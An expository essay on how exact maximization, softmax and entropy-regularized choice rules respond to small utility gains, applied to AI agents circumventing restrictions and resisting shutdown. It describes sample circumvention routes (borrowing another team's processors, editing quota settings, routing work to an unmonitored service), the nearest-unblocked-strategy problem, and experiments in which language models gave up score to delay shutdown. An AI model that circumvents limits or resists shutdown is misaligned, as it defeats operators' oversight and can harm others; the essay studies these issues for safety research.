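# How small utility gains change choices: exact maximization compared with softmax and KL-regularized policies

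## The argument that any positive gain is enough

Designers restrict AI systems with measures such as shutdown buttons, spending limits and blocks on internet access. A restriction usually rules out some plans that would serve the system's goal better, so the system can gain by getting around it, though often only slightly. How much a small gain matters depends on the rule that turns the values of the system's options into a choice. Under exact maximization (arg-max), the system always takes an action with the highest value, so even a tiny advantage decides the choice. Under smooth rules, such as the softmax policies of machine learning and the quantal response models that economists fit to human choices, better actions are more likely but not certain, and a tiny advantage changes the probabilities only a little.

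According to an influential argument in AI safety, an agent that maximizes utility exactly will circumvent a restriction for any gain in utility, however small.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers an outcome. Actions rarely have certain outcomes, so decision theorists compare them by expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability given the action:

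EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is worth 5 in either weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. The expected utilities are 5 for taking the umbrella and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it, so the walker should take it. The decision depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If the values 5, 0 and 10 become 4, 2 and 8, the walker ranks the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

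Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change the preferences they represent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveller values Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 0.75 and Cardiff at 1. Multiplying by four and adding one turns these into 1, 4 and 5. On both scales, the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam.

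### The steps

1. An agent maximizes expected utility: it always takes an action whose expected utility is the highest available.
2. A restriction lowers the expected utility that the agent can reach while it complies.
3. Some available action defeats the restriction, and the expected utility of that action, with all its costs counted, is higher than that of the best permitted action.
4. Therefore the agent takes that action, or some other forbidden action that is better still, whatever the size of the difference.

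The difference in step 3 is the utility gap, g, which is the agent's estimate of the value of the circumventing action minus its estimate of the value of the best permitted action. Suppose an agent has a computing job to finish. The permitted plan has an expected utility of 1.00. The circumventing plan, which borrows processors outside the agent's quota to finish slightly sooner, has an expected utility of 1.01, so g = 0.01. An exact maximizer takes the circumventing plan. It would also do so at 1.0001 but not at 0.9999, a jump in behaviour that comes from the choice rule itself.

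The same argument appears in formal work on shutdown. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, described "default incentives for rational agents" to resist shutdown and changes to their preferences. Elliott Thornley (2024) later proved a theorem about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make a press less likely. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the result, an agent that prefers some prospect in which nobody presses the button to some prospect in which somebody does will reliably choose to prevent the press. The proof does not depend on how strong the preference is, though it does assume, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that they do not depend on which options are available, and that the agent plans by reasoning backwards from the end.

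### One pink car

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Mild optimization*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, considers whether giving the agent a modest goal that it can finish would avoid this problem. Its example is an AI whose only task is to paint one car pink. The AI's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing.

But the AI can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. Its expected utility equals its probability of success, so a plan with a 0.9999 chance of a pink car outranks one with a 0.999 chance. Yudkowsky also argued that if for every plan there is a better one that takes one more erg of energy (a ten-millionth of a joule), the AI has reason to use up all the energy in the universe.

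Suppose the owners of the paint shop cap the AI's budget, and the cap holds it to the 0.999 plan. Getting around the cap could then add up to 0.0009 in expected utility, and an exact maximizer will do it if the effort loses less than that. The limited goal restricts the size of the gain but doesn't eliminate it. Lowering the standard of success doesn't help much either. A rule that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 allows an ordinary paint job, but also an extreme plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success. Yudkowsky wanted "mild optimization", meaning an agent that paints the car and stops.

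The example depends on the agent estimating its chances accurately. A real system's estimate of its own success might be off by far more than 0.0009, so the apparent advantage of the extreme plan could be entirely error. An exact maximizer acts on its estimates whether or not they are accurate, so an error in the wrong direction can make it choose the extreme plan even when that plan has no real advantage.

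### A gain net of effort and risk

Step 3 requires the benefit of breaking the restriction to outweigh all the downsides of the attempt. Many ordinary safeguards work by ensuring that it doesn't.

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, compared an AI's best "rogue" option with its best non-rogue option. The value of going rogue depends on the chance of success, what success brings, what the AI must do along the way and how bad failure would be. Carlsmith compared this with what the AI would get by behaving. His everyday example is an employee who considers hacking into her company's payment system. Besides the money, her choice may depend on whether she objects to theft, fears prison or likes her job.

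Some invented numbers show how the running example could arise. Let successful circumvention be worth 1.12 and failed circumvention 0.12, since the operators then shut the agent down. Let the effort cost 0.01 and the chance of success be 0.90. The plan is worth

0.90 × 1.12 + 0.10 × 0.12 − 0.01 = 1.01,

which leaves g = 0.01 over the permitted plan. The prize itself was 0.12, twelve times as large, and risk and effort consumed most of it. If better monitoring cuts the chance of success to 0.88, the plan is worth 0.99 and the exact maximizer complies. So the argument gives no support to the claim that agents will break every restriction that costs them something. They will break those for which the sum comes out positive.

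Carlsmith thinks the classic case for AI takeover made the step from "this would be of some use" to "the AI will do it" look easier than it generally is, because it concentrated on a superintelligence that could take over the world with little effort and by many routes. For such a system, trying has almost no downsides, so it needs to see only some advantage in having taken over. For a system that might fail, the inference requires weighing all the advantages and disadvantages of trying.

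Yudkowsky expects a positive sum somewhere because there are so many options. His Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI with the goal of making people happy that starts planning to give them heroin. The programmers subtract 100 units of utility from any outcome in which the AI administers heroin, and the AI turns to cocaine. They then penalize all forcible drugging by the AI, and it plans to pay humans to do the drugging. Each penalty makes one action worse but leaves similar actions nearly as good as before. A designer could check every square in noughts and crosses for loopholes, but a system that acts in the real world has too many options for anyone to list, and step 3 requires only one of them to have a positive sum.

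### Not searching for the way around

Yudkowsky drew a design rule from this. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* says that designers should build an advanced AI so that it never comes into conflict with its human operators, and that they should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them. In Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, he writes that designers should not let an AI run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, "even if we expect the search to come up empty".

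Yudkowsky's example is a computer that its builders cut off from the internet. If the AI is looking for a connection, the builders are relying on having thought of every route, including odd ones such as modulating the computer's memory accesses to send mobile-phone signals. Yudkowsky would have them first build an AI that would not use the internet even if it had access, and then cut the cable as a fallback. Nuclear engineers likewise build a containment shell around a reactor without intending the core to melt.

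The principle is hard to carry out, and Yudkowsky treats the method as an open problem. A thorough general search for ways to fetch coffee will turn up ways for the searcher to avoid being switched off, because a machine can't fetch coffee when it is off. One proposal tries to make the gap between staying on and shutting down exactly zero by giving the agent, on shutdown, the reward it expected to earn by staying on. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a critique of a scheme in which a machine learns its goal from human behaviour, objects that an exactly indifferent agent's choice is often undefined.

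The any-gain argument supports the principle. If every positive gap leads to circumvention, a design is safe only when the gap is zero or negative for every action the agent might discover, and nobody can check all of those actions. Part of the principle holds without the argument, because searching for ways around a safeguard wastes computation even if the agent seldom acts on what it finds. But the case for treating a gap of 0.01 as seriously as a gap of 10 depends on exact maximization.

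### From "slightly better" to "chosen"

Steps 2 and 3 concern values, step 4 concerns behaviour, and step 1 connects them. Even if the circumventing plan is better by 0.01, that alone does not imply that the agent will take it every time.

Expected utility theory alone does not establish that any positive gain is enough to change an agent's choice. The theory ranks actions, and in the form philosophers usually defend, it is an account of how agents ought to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists treat a preference as a judgement that explains choices and is distinct from them. An agent can then judge one plan slightly better and still sometimes take the other. Some economists instead hold that preferences merely represent choice behaviour, which leaves almost no gap between preferring and choosing. Yudkowsky suspected that his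 disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was about a similar question. In a comment on Arbital, he asked whether advanced agents will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought they would, and he took Christiano to think they would not.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, so it can describe agents that do not always choose the option with the highest utility. In the running example, which has two plans, the probability of circumventing describes the whole policy. An exact maximizer's policy sets that probability to 1. Three measures help compare policies.

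- **Log-odds** are the natural logarithm of the probability of one option divided by the probability of the other. A policy that takes the circumventing plan a quarter of the time has log-odds of ln(0.25/0.75), about −1.10, in favour of circumvention. Even chances give log-odds of zero.
- **Entropy** measures how spread out a policy's probabilities are: multiply each probability by its own logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign. Two equally likely plans give 0.69, the most that two options allow. A policy that is certain of its action has an entropy of zero, whichever action that is.
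- **KL divergence** (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures how far one policy has moved from another, the reference policy. For each action, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. Its unit, like that of entropy when one uses natural logarithms, is the nat.

Suppose the reference policy circumvents one time in a hundred. Four policies for the same two plans then compare as follows.

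| Probability of circumventing | Log-odds of circumventing | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (the reference) | −4.60 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −3.89 | 0.098 | 0.004 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.61 |
| 1 (exact maximization) | infinite | 0 | 4.61 |

Raising an action's probability from 1% to 2% produces very little KL divergence from the original policy, while raising it from 1% to 100% produces more than a thousand times as much.

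Unlike these figures, g depends on the scale of the utilities. Multiplying both plans' utilities by 100 makes them 100 and 101 and raises the gap to 1, but the agent's preferences don't change. A gap of 0.01 is therefore small only in comparison with something else, such as the gap between either plan and total failure. If total failure is worth 0 on the original scale, the agent would accept just under a 1 percent risk of it to gain the circumventing plan's extra value. A rule that turns the size of g into a probability needs such a comparison, but an exact maximizer does not, because it responds only to whether g is above or below zero.

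## Why exact maximization makes choices jump

In the running example, the permitted plan is worth 1 and the circumventing plan 1 + g. An exact maximizer's probability of circumventing is

- 0 if g < 0,
- undetermined if g = 0,
- 1 if g > 0.

At g = 0 the two plans have equal value, so maximization permits either one, or a coin toss between them. The agent obtains a value of max(1, 1 + g), which stays at 1 while g is negative and then rises continuously with g.

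| Gap g | Probability of circumventing | Value the agent obtains |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.0001 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | undetermined | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1.0001 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |

Moving the gap from −0.0001 to 0.0001 barely changes the agent's value but reverses its behaviour. New evidence can have the same effect if it moves the agent's estimate of the gap across zero. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about how a community should divide its effort among causes, Gavin and Jan call this "flickering". When the two best options are nearly equal, small changes in information make people switch repeatedly between them. The post describes cases in which people lost years by switching.

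### The maximum theorem

In 1959 Claude Berge proved a general result about this contrast, now known as the maximum theorem. It applies to an agent whose circumstances can vary, under three conditions. The value of an action must depend continuously on the action and the circumstances. The set of available actions must also change continuously with the circumstances. And that set must be compact, which for numerical choices means that it is bounded and includes its endpoints.

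Under these conditions, the best achievable value varies continuously with the circumstances, but the choice can still jump. For the choice, Berge proved only that after a small enough change in circumstances, every best action is close to one that was best before. Some actions that were best before can suddenly stop being best. In the running example, both plans are best at g = 0, and the slightest change in g eliminates one of them.

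If there is always exactly one best action, the choice also changes continuously. Suppose the agent can borrow any amount x of processor time up to some limit, and borrowing x adds gx − x²/2 to its value. The best amount is zero when g is negative and g when g is positive (up to the limit), so a tiny incentive produces a tiny violation. Exact maximization produces a jump when the good options are far apart and nothing between them is as good, as with leaving a shutdown button alone and disabling it.

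### The agent's loss and other people's

An agent that picks the worse of two plans loses the difference in their utilities, so if the circumventing plan is better by 0.01 and the agent complies anyway, it loses 0.01. The loss from mistaken estimates is also limited. If every estimate is within 0.005 of the true utility, the plan with the highest estimate is at most 0.01 worse than the best plan, however many plans there are.

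Harm to others has no such limit. Suppose the borrowed processors were running another team's backup, and losing it would harm that team by 50 on the same scale. If the agent's utility function omits this harm, then as g moves from just below zero to just above it, the agent gains almost nothing while the harm to the team jumps from 0 to 50. The agent would make the same choice if the harm were 5 million. If the utility function included the team's loss, g would be about −50 and the agent would comply. The continuity that Berge proved applies only to the quantity the agent maximizes, so harm left out of that quantity can change abruptly.

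### Penalties and the routes they miss

The jump can also help the designers. If the circumventing plan is better by 0.01, a penalty of 0.011 makes it worse by 0.001, and the probability of circumventing falls from 1 to 0. Under a smooth choice rule, the same penalty might lower the probability only slightly. If the agent expects the operators to catch it one time in ten, the penalty must be ten times as large, 0.11, but it still deters the agent completely. A designer who knew every route around a restriction, and roughly what each was worth, could stop an exact maximizer with small penalties.

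This is not very reassuring when there are many routes. Suppose the designers penalize every route they recognize by 0.02, twice the largest gain they know of.

| Plan | Value before penalties | Value after penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the quota | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Borrow another team's processors | 1.0100 | 0.9900 |
| Run the job under a second account | 1.0080 | 0.9880 |
| Edit the quota setting | 1.0050 | 0.9850 |
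| Pass the work to a service that the quota doesn't cover (unrecognized) | 1.0001 | 1.0001 |

The agent now passes its work to the outside service. Before the penalties, this was the least attractive way around the quota. The agent would never have chosen it in tests, so the designers had no chance to notice it. The penalties lowered the agent's utility by only 0.0099 and did not restore compliance.

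Finding most of the profitable routes doesn't help much. If there are 500 and the designers independently have a 99 percent chance of recognizing each one, the chance that they recognize them all is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent.

Yudkowsky calls this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy", and in his heroin example it recurs after each new patch. On Arbital he gives three preconditions. The system must be searching for whatever satisfies some criterion, so that blocking one answer leads it to a similar one. The range of possible actions must be too rich for anyone to describe every neighbour of the blocked action. And the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value, since otherwise they could tell the system to avoid everything bad. For example, if a poor chess program keeps moving its queen to the right-hand edge of the board and its programmers forbid that, it may move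 the queen to the left-hand edge for the same reason. People behave similarly when a new law bans a profitable scheme and they switch to a close variant that barely satisfies the letter of the law.

Yudkowsky concludes that designers should list the kinds of action an AI may take, instead of letting it consider everything except what they have thought to forbid. Christiano, replying on the same page, largely accepted the problem but doubted that it would arise in practice. He thought people were unlikely to build a system that maximizes an explicit goal minus ad hoc penalties, "because that looks totally doomed". Neither disputes that penalties leave gaps when a system does maximize over a rich set of options.

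### Three assumptions behind the jump

The agent's choice is a step function of the true gap only if it compares values exactly. Suppose instead that its estimate of the gap is normally distributed around the true gap, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the agent acts on its current estimate, it will circumvent about 50.4 percent of the time when the true gap is 0.0001, and about 84 percent of the time when it is 0.01. Its choice still switches abruptly when the estimated gap crosses zero, but the probability that it circumvents rises smoothly with the true gap.

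The agent must also choose by value alone. An agent that discards forbidden actions before comparing the rest ignores the value of the forbidden actions, and an agent that deliberately randomizes may respond only weakly to value.

The remaining assumption is that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that, given any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent, the slightest improvement to either option settles the choice. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls this a "knife edge". Designers who want an agent that neither resists nor seeks shutdown would have to make shutdown and continued operation exactly equal in value to the agent, and they will rarely manage it.

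Thornley's alternative is an agent with incomplete preferences. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. For example, someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. Adding chocolate chips to the mint might not change this, even if they would always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No assignment of utilities can represent this pattern, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, while mint with chips would need a higher utility than plain mint.

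A standard objection is that such an agent can be exploited. It might swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than it started with. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but engineers only need it to be possible.

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run lasts until somebody shuts the agent down. Between runs of different lengths, the agent would have no preference, however much one of them was improved. In practice an agent is never sure when it will be shut down, so its options are gambles over run lengths. Thornley argues that a competent agent which lacks a preference between outcomes won't give up anything to make one of them more likely, just as somebody who is happy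 with any of the ice cream flavours on a prize wheel won't bribe the seller to bias the spin. He calls this property neutrality.

His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90 percent chance of a short run with 1 paperclip and a 10 percent chance of a longer run with 3. Resisting reduces the total by one paperclip in either run and reverses the chances, giving a 10 percent chance of a short run with 0 and a 90 percent chance of a longer run with 2. The expected totals are 1.2 for allowing shutdown and 1.8 for resisting, so an agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each run length. It allows shutdown because that yields one more paperclip in both cases.

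The protection covers only the timing of shutdown. If resisting yielded 0.0001 more paperclips at each run length, a neutral agent would resist every time, so Thornley has to assume that resisting always loses the agent some utility. Between two plans that end at the same time, the agent can be as sensitive to small gains as any other maximizer, so the proposal would not stop it from exceeding a processor quota for a gain of 0.01.

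### Training agents to choose at random

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested the training method on simple agents that collect coins in small grids. In the main grid, a run lasts four moves, or eight if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. The agent can reach a coin worth 3 in a long run, but at most 2 in a short one. The researchers discounted the agent's reward each time it repeated a run length within a series of runs. The agent had no memory of earlier runs and so couldn't alternate on purpose. It therefore got the most reward by choosing between the two lengths at random with equal probability.

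Agents with a conventional reward learned to press the button almost every time, while those with the discounted reward pressed it about half the time. The entropy of the choice between the two run lengths, which is 1 bit for an even split, averaged 0.20 bits for the conventional agents and 0.99 for the others. The conventional agents collected 94 percent of the coins available for the run length they had chosen, and the others collected 90 percent. In another grid, the researchers fixed one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's from 0.1 to 10. The entropy stayed above 0.5 bits, equivalent to a split of about 89 to 11, so even a tenfold difference in value did not fully determine the choice.

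The 90 percent figure leaves out the value an agent loses by randomizing. An agent that takes the 3-coin on half its runs and the 2-coin on the other half averages 2.5, while one that always presses the button gets 3. David Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this loss has no upper limit, because a fully neutral agent would keep randomizing however many coins the longer run offered. He argues that longer runs are often worth having, since an agent can use the time to do more good.

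Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks, including four language models. They later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused their language-model results, and reran those experiments. The corrected version, from October 2026, includes a test with small gains. In one prompt, a model is drafting a speech and can spend time requesting extra computing priority. The request lowers the speech's score by two points no matter when shutdown comes, but it makes a late shutdown more likely, which raises the expected score from 5.45 to 5.90.

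On this test, the four models gave something up to influence shutdown in 71 to 93 percent of their answers after conventional fine-tuning, and in 45 to 73 percent after fine-tuning with the discounted reward. A fully neutral model would never do this, so the training brought the models only part of the way to neutrality. Extra randomness alone probably doesn't explain the change, because two of the models fell below 50 percent, and more random choices could only have brought them down towards 50 percent.

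Exact maximizers of expected score would have paid every time, but the models sometimes refused even before fine-tuning. At that stage, Qwen3-14B paid in 62 percent of its answers on the small-gain test and in 81 percent on a test that was not limited to small gains. gpt-oss-20b paid about 93 percent of the time on both. The prompts also included an instruction to consider what the models actually wanted, so some refusals may reflect aims other than a high score.

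## How a softmax policy responds to a small gain

Under a softmax policy, each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its utility divided by a temperature, τ:

P(a) = exp(U(a)/τ) / Σ exp(U(b)/τ)

The sum runs over all available actions. The temperature is a positive number on the same scale as the utilities. At a very high temperature, all actions are almost equally likely. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the best action approaches 1 if there is only one best action. Gao and Pavel (2017) explain in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* that the name "softmax" combines "soft" and "argmax". Economists usually call the same formula the logit choice rule.

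With only the two plans of the running example, worth 1 and 1 + g, the formula simplifies to

P(circumvent) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/τ)),

which makes the log-odds of circumventing exactly g/τ. Adding a constant to both utilities changes nothing, and neither does multiplying both utilities and the temperature by the same number.

Raising one option's utility by g multiplies its odds of being chosen by exp(g/τ), however many options there are, because its own term in the formula grows by that factor and the other terms stay the same. At a temperature τ of 0.1, a gain of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 1.105. This raises a probability of 50 percent to 52.5 percent, or a probability of 1 percent to 1.1 percent.

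### Near-ties give near-even odds

The effect of a 0.01 gain depends on the temperature. The last column of the table applies the same formula to a choice between the permitted plan, worth 1, and total failure, worth 0.

| Temperature | P(circumvent) if g = 0.01 | P(circumvent) if g = −0.01 | P(total failure), if the permitted plan is the only alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% | 49.75% | 26.9% |
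| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.0045% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 26.9% | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 0.005% | practically 0 |

At temperatures of 1 and 0.1, the small gain barely changes the agent's behaviour, and the agent circumvents the restriction about half the time. Softmax gives two plans of nearly equal value nearly equal probabilities, and a prohibition on one of them matters only if the utilities reflect it. A policy that starts from unequal probabilities can behave differently. When the circumventing plan is slightly worse, an exact maximizer always complies, but a softmax agent at a temperature of 0.1 still circumvents the restriction 47.5 percent of the time.

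Small penalties therefore deter a softmax agent only weakly. A penalty of 0.011 stops an exact maximizer from circumventing, but at a temperature of 0.1 it lowers a softmax agent's probability of circumventing only from 52.5 to 49.75 percent. To lower that probability to 1 percent, the designers must bring the gap to about −4.6τ, or −0.46, which requires a penalty of 0.47, or 47 times the gain from circumventing.

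The last column shows why designers can't keep raising the temperature until small gains stop mattering. At a temperature of 1, the agent chooses total failure more than a quarter of the time. A useful agent needs a temperature well below the difference in utility between success and failure, but the temperature can still be well above a gap of 0.01.

Under softmax, any improvement to an option raises its odds of being chosen, if only slightly, whereas Thornley's agent can lack a preference between two options even after one of them improves.

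### The steepest possible response

The rate at which the probability of circumventing rises with the gap is

dP/dg = P(1 − P)/τ.

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, where it equals one quarter, so the slope is never more than 1/(4τ). If the gap grows by 0.01, the probability rises by at most 0.25 percentage points at a temperature of 1 and 2.5 points at a temperature of 0.1. At a temperature of 0.001, the bound is 250 points, which has no effect because a probability can't rise by more than 100 points.

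The slope is steepest at a tie, where an exact maximizer's choice switches abruptly. It is much flatter for an action the agent rarely takes, falling to about 1/25 of its maximum at a probability of 1 percent.

When several utilities change at once, the limit is twice as high, because one plan's utility can rise by 0.005 while another's falls by 0.005, changing the gap between them by 0.01. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that 1/(2τ) is the lowest limit that holds for the probabilities as a whole, under any of a standard family of distance measures. Many earlier papers had assumed a limit twice that size. At a temperature of 0.1, errors of up to 0.005 in each estimate can therefore change an action's probability by at most 2.5 percentage points, whereas the same errors can make an exact maximizer switch from one action to another.

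This limit is also useful when agents respond to one another. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) considers very large populations in which each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. If the temperature is high enough, a change in the population's behaviour causes a smaller change in the agents' responses, so repeated adjustments converge instead of oscillating.

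### Maximizing utility plus entropy

The softmax formula follows from several different assumptions, and each gives the randomness a different source. One possibility is that the agent spreads its choices deliberately. Suppose it chooses a whole policy and values each policy by its expected utility plus τ times its entropy. If it circumvents with probability p, the total is

1 + pg + τ[−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

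The derivative with respect to p is g − τ ln(p/(1 − p)). Setting this to zero gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = g/τ, which is the softmax policy. The second derivative, −τ/(p(1 − p)), is always negative, so the total is strictly concave and the softmax policy is its only maximum. Gao and Pavel give the corresponding result for any number of options.

A softmax policy therefore exactly maximizes a different objective, one that includes an entropy term. Without that term, the total is 1 + pg, a straight line in p. The line is highest at p = 0 when g is negative and at p = 1 when g is positive, so the best policy jumps when g changes sign. The entropy term turns the line into a curve with a single peak, and a small change in g moves the peak only a little. This is the case in Berge's theorem where there is always exactly one best choice, as with the agent that could borrow any amount of processor time.

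With a gap of g = 0.01 and a temperature of 0.1, the agent circumvents 52.5 percent of the time. Always circumventing would add 0.00475 to its expected utility but lose 0.069 from the entropy term. The any-gain argument still applies in the sense that the agent will choose the better of two distributions, however small the difference. But the best distribution at g = 0.01 is almost the same as the best one at g = 0, so the argument no longer implies that the agent will always circumvent.

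An agent might have good reasons to spread its choices, such as learning about options that currently look second-best. Gavin and Jan recommend that a community start at a high temperature and lower it as the community learns from what happens, gradually approaching arg-max.

With n options, the softmax policy loses at most τ ln n in expected utility compared with always taking the best action. The softmax policy maximizes expected utility plus τ times entropy, so its total is at least as high as that of always taking the best action, which has no entropy. Its loss in expected utility is therefore at most τ times its entropy, and entropy is never more than ln n. With two plans and a temperature of 0.1, the limit is 0.069, while the actual loss at g = 0.01 is 0.00475.

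### Entropy in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually trains an agent to maximize expected reward. The maximum-entropy version adds the entropy of the agent's policy at each step to this objective, weighted by a temperature. According to *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), the objective reduces to the usual one as the temperature goes to zero.

Soft Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation and uses a softmax of those values as its policy. Soft actor-critic trains one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their values. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) proves that an idealized version of the method, soft policy iteration, converges to the optimal policy for the combined objective. The method includes the entropy term to encourage exploration and stabilize training, and the paper reports better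 results than leading methods of the time, including one with a deterministic actor.

Over many steps, the values in the softmax include future entropy as well as future reward. Lee (2020), in *Advanced Policies*, writes out these "soft" values and distinguishes the entropy term from a penalty that only limits how far each training update moves the policy. Unlike the penalty, the entropy term changes which policy is optimal.

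Future entropy can enlarge a small gap in value between two plans. Suppose the circumventing plan is worth 0.01 more than the permitted plan before future entropy is counted, and leaves the agent with two equally good ways to finish the job, while the permitted plan leaves only one. At a temperature τ of 0.1, with no discounting, the extra choice adds τ ln 2, or about 0.069, to the value of circumventing. This raises the probability of circumventing from 52.5 to 68.9 percent. The entropy term that smooths the agent's choices therefore also rewards the agent for keeping its options open.

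### Maximizing utility plus noise

An agent that always takes whatever looks best at the moment can also produce a softmax pattern, if random errors affect how good each option looks. The agent chooses the option with the highest U + ε, where each option has its own independent error ε. Its choices follow the softmax formula if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, in which the probability that an error is below c is exp(−exp(−c/τ)). Bierlaire starts from the same assumptions in *Derivation of the logit model*.

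One way to see why is to treat the choice as a race in which each option finishes at time exp(−(U + ε)/τ), so the option with the highest noisy utility finishes first. With Gumbel errors, each finishing time behaves like the wait for a random event, such as a click on a Geiger counter, that occurs at an average rate of exp(U/τ). If two options have rates r and s, the option with rate r finishes first with probability r/(r + s). Substituting exp(U/τ) for each rate gives the softmax formula.

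The noise can represent either mistakes by the chooser or factors the observer can't see. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018), a guide to quantal response models, mentions both interpretations and notes that economists more often attribute the noise to unobserved variables. For example, an economist might see which route a commuter takes but not how much she dislikes a particular junction.

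The interpretation matters for a restriction on AI systems. Suppose 52.5 percent of a group of agents' choices are circumventions. If the agents make fresh errors each time, each might circumvent the restriction on about half of its opportunities. If they have stable tastes that observers can't see, 52.5 percent of them might circumvent it every time and the rest never. In that case each agent is an exact maximizer, and a small gain can completely reverse the behaviour of any agent close to its tipping point. The group's average would still change smoothly, so observers would have to watch the same agents make the choice repeatedly to tell which interpretation is right.

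The shape of the error distribution makes little difference near a tie. At a true gap of 0.01, normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 led the agent to circumvent 84 percent of the time. If the errors in the gap had the same standard deviation but came from Gumbel noise on the two plans, the figure would be 86 percent.

For plans that are much worse, however, the shape of the error distribution matters a lot. With a gap of −0.05, five standard deviations below zero, an agent with normal errors circumvents about once in 3.5 million choices, and one with Gumbel errors about once in 8,700. A softmax policy fitted to choices between nearly equal options could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how often an agent will do something it regards as much worse.

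### Keeping the odds between two options constant

In 1959, the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a choice axiom that requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. If an agent takes the circumventing plan 1.105 times as often as the permitted plan when those are its only choices, the ratio must remain 1.105 when a third plan becomes available.

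Suppose the third plan is worth 0.90 and the temperature is 0.1. The probabilities become 44.7 percent for the circumventing plan, 40.4 percent for the permitted plan and 14.9 percent for the third. Both original plans lose probability, but the ratio between them is unchanged. The axiom is less plausible when the new option is nearly a copy of an old one.

If every option has some chance of being chosen, the axiom implies that each has a positive weight and that its probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The axiom does not specify how the weights depend on utility. The simplest choice is to use the utilities themselves as weights, but Goeree and colleagues point out that this rule breaks down when utilities are negative and that adding a constant to every utility changes the probabilities. In the running example, weights of 1 and 1.01 give the circumventing plan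 a probability of 50.25 percent. Adding 9 to both utilities lowers this to 50.02 percent, although the agent's preferences are the same.

Exponential weights solve both problems, since an exponential is always positive and a constant added to every utility cancels out. They are also the only smooth solution. If the odds depend only on the difference between two utilities, raising any utility by a fixed amount must multiply its weight by a fixed factor, as an exponential does. The factor for an increase of one unit determines the temperature.

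Luce's axiom requires the odds between any two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. An agent's choices can meet this condition whether the agent randomizes deliberately, makes errors or has hidden tastes. Finding that the choices satisfy the axiom therefore doesn't show why they vary.

### Random choices that still jump

Randomness alone doesn't make an agent respond smoothly. In epsilon-greedy choice, a simple alternative to softmax, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it picks uniformly at random from all the actions. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers this as an exploration method for deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action.

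If ε is 0.1 and there are two plans, the agent circumvents 5 percent of the time when the gap is slightly negative and 95 percent of the time when it is slightly positive. This jump is smaller than an exact maximizer's, but an arbitrarily small gain can still trigger it. A larger ε shrinks the jump further but makes the agent act randomly more often.

When the gap is slightly negative, though, epsilon-greedy choice looks safer than softmax at a temperature of 0.1, which leads to circumvention almost half the time. But when epsilon-greedy choice picks at random, it is as likely to pick a disastrous action as a slightly inferior one, whereas softmax makes worse actions less likely. At that temperature, softmax gives an action whose utility is 1 below the best at most a 0.0045 percent chance. Epsilon-greedy choice with ε at 0.1 and two actions would give it a 5 percent chance.

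### The same formula as a privacy guarantee

Privacy researchers use the softmax formula to limit the effect of small changes. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one person's record can change the probability of any published result only by a limited factor. Always publishing the highest-scoring result can't guarantee this, because a single record may decide a near-tie.

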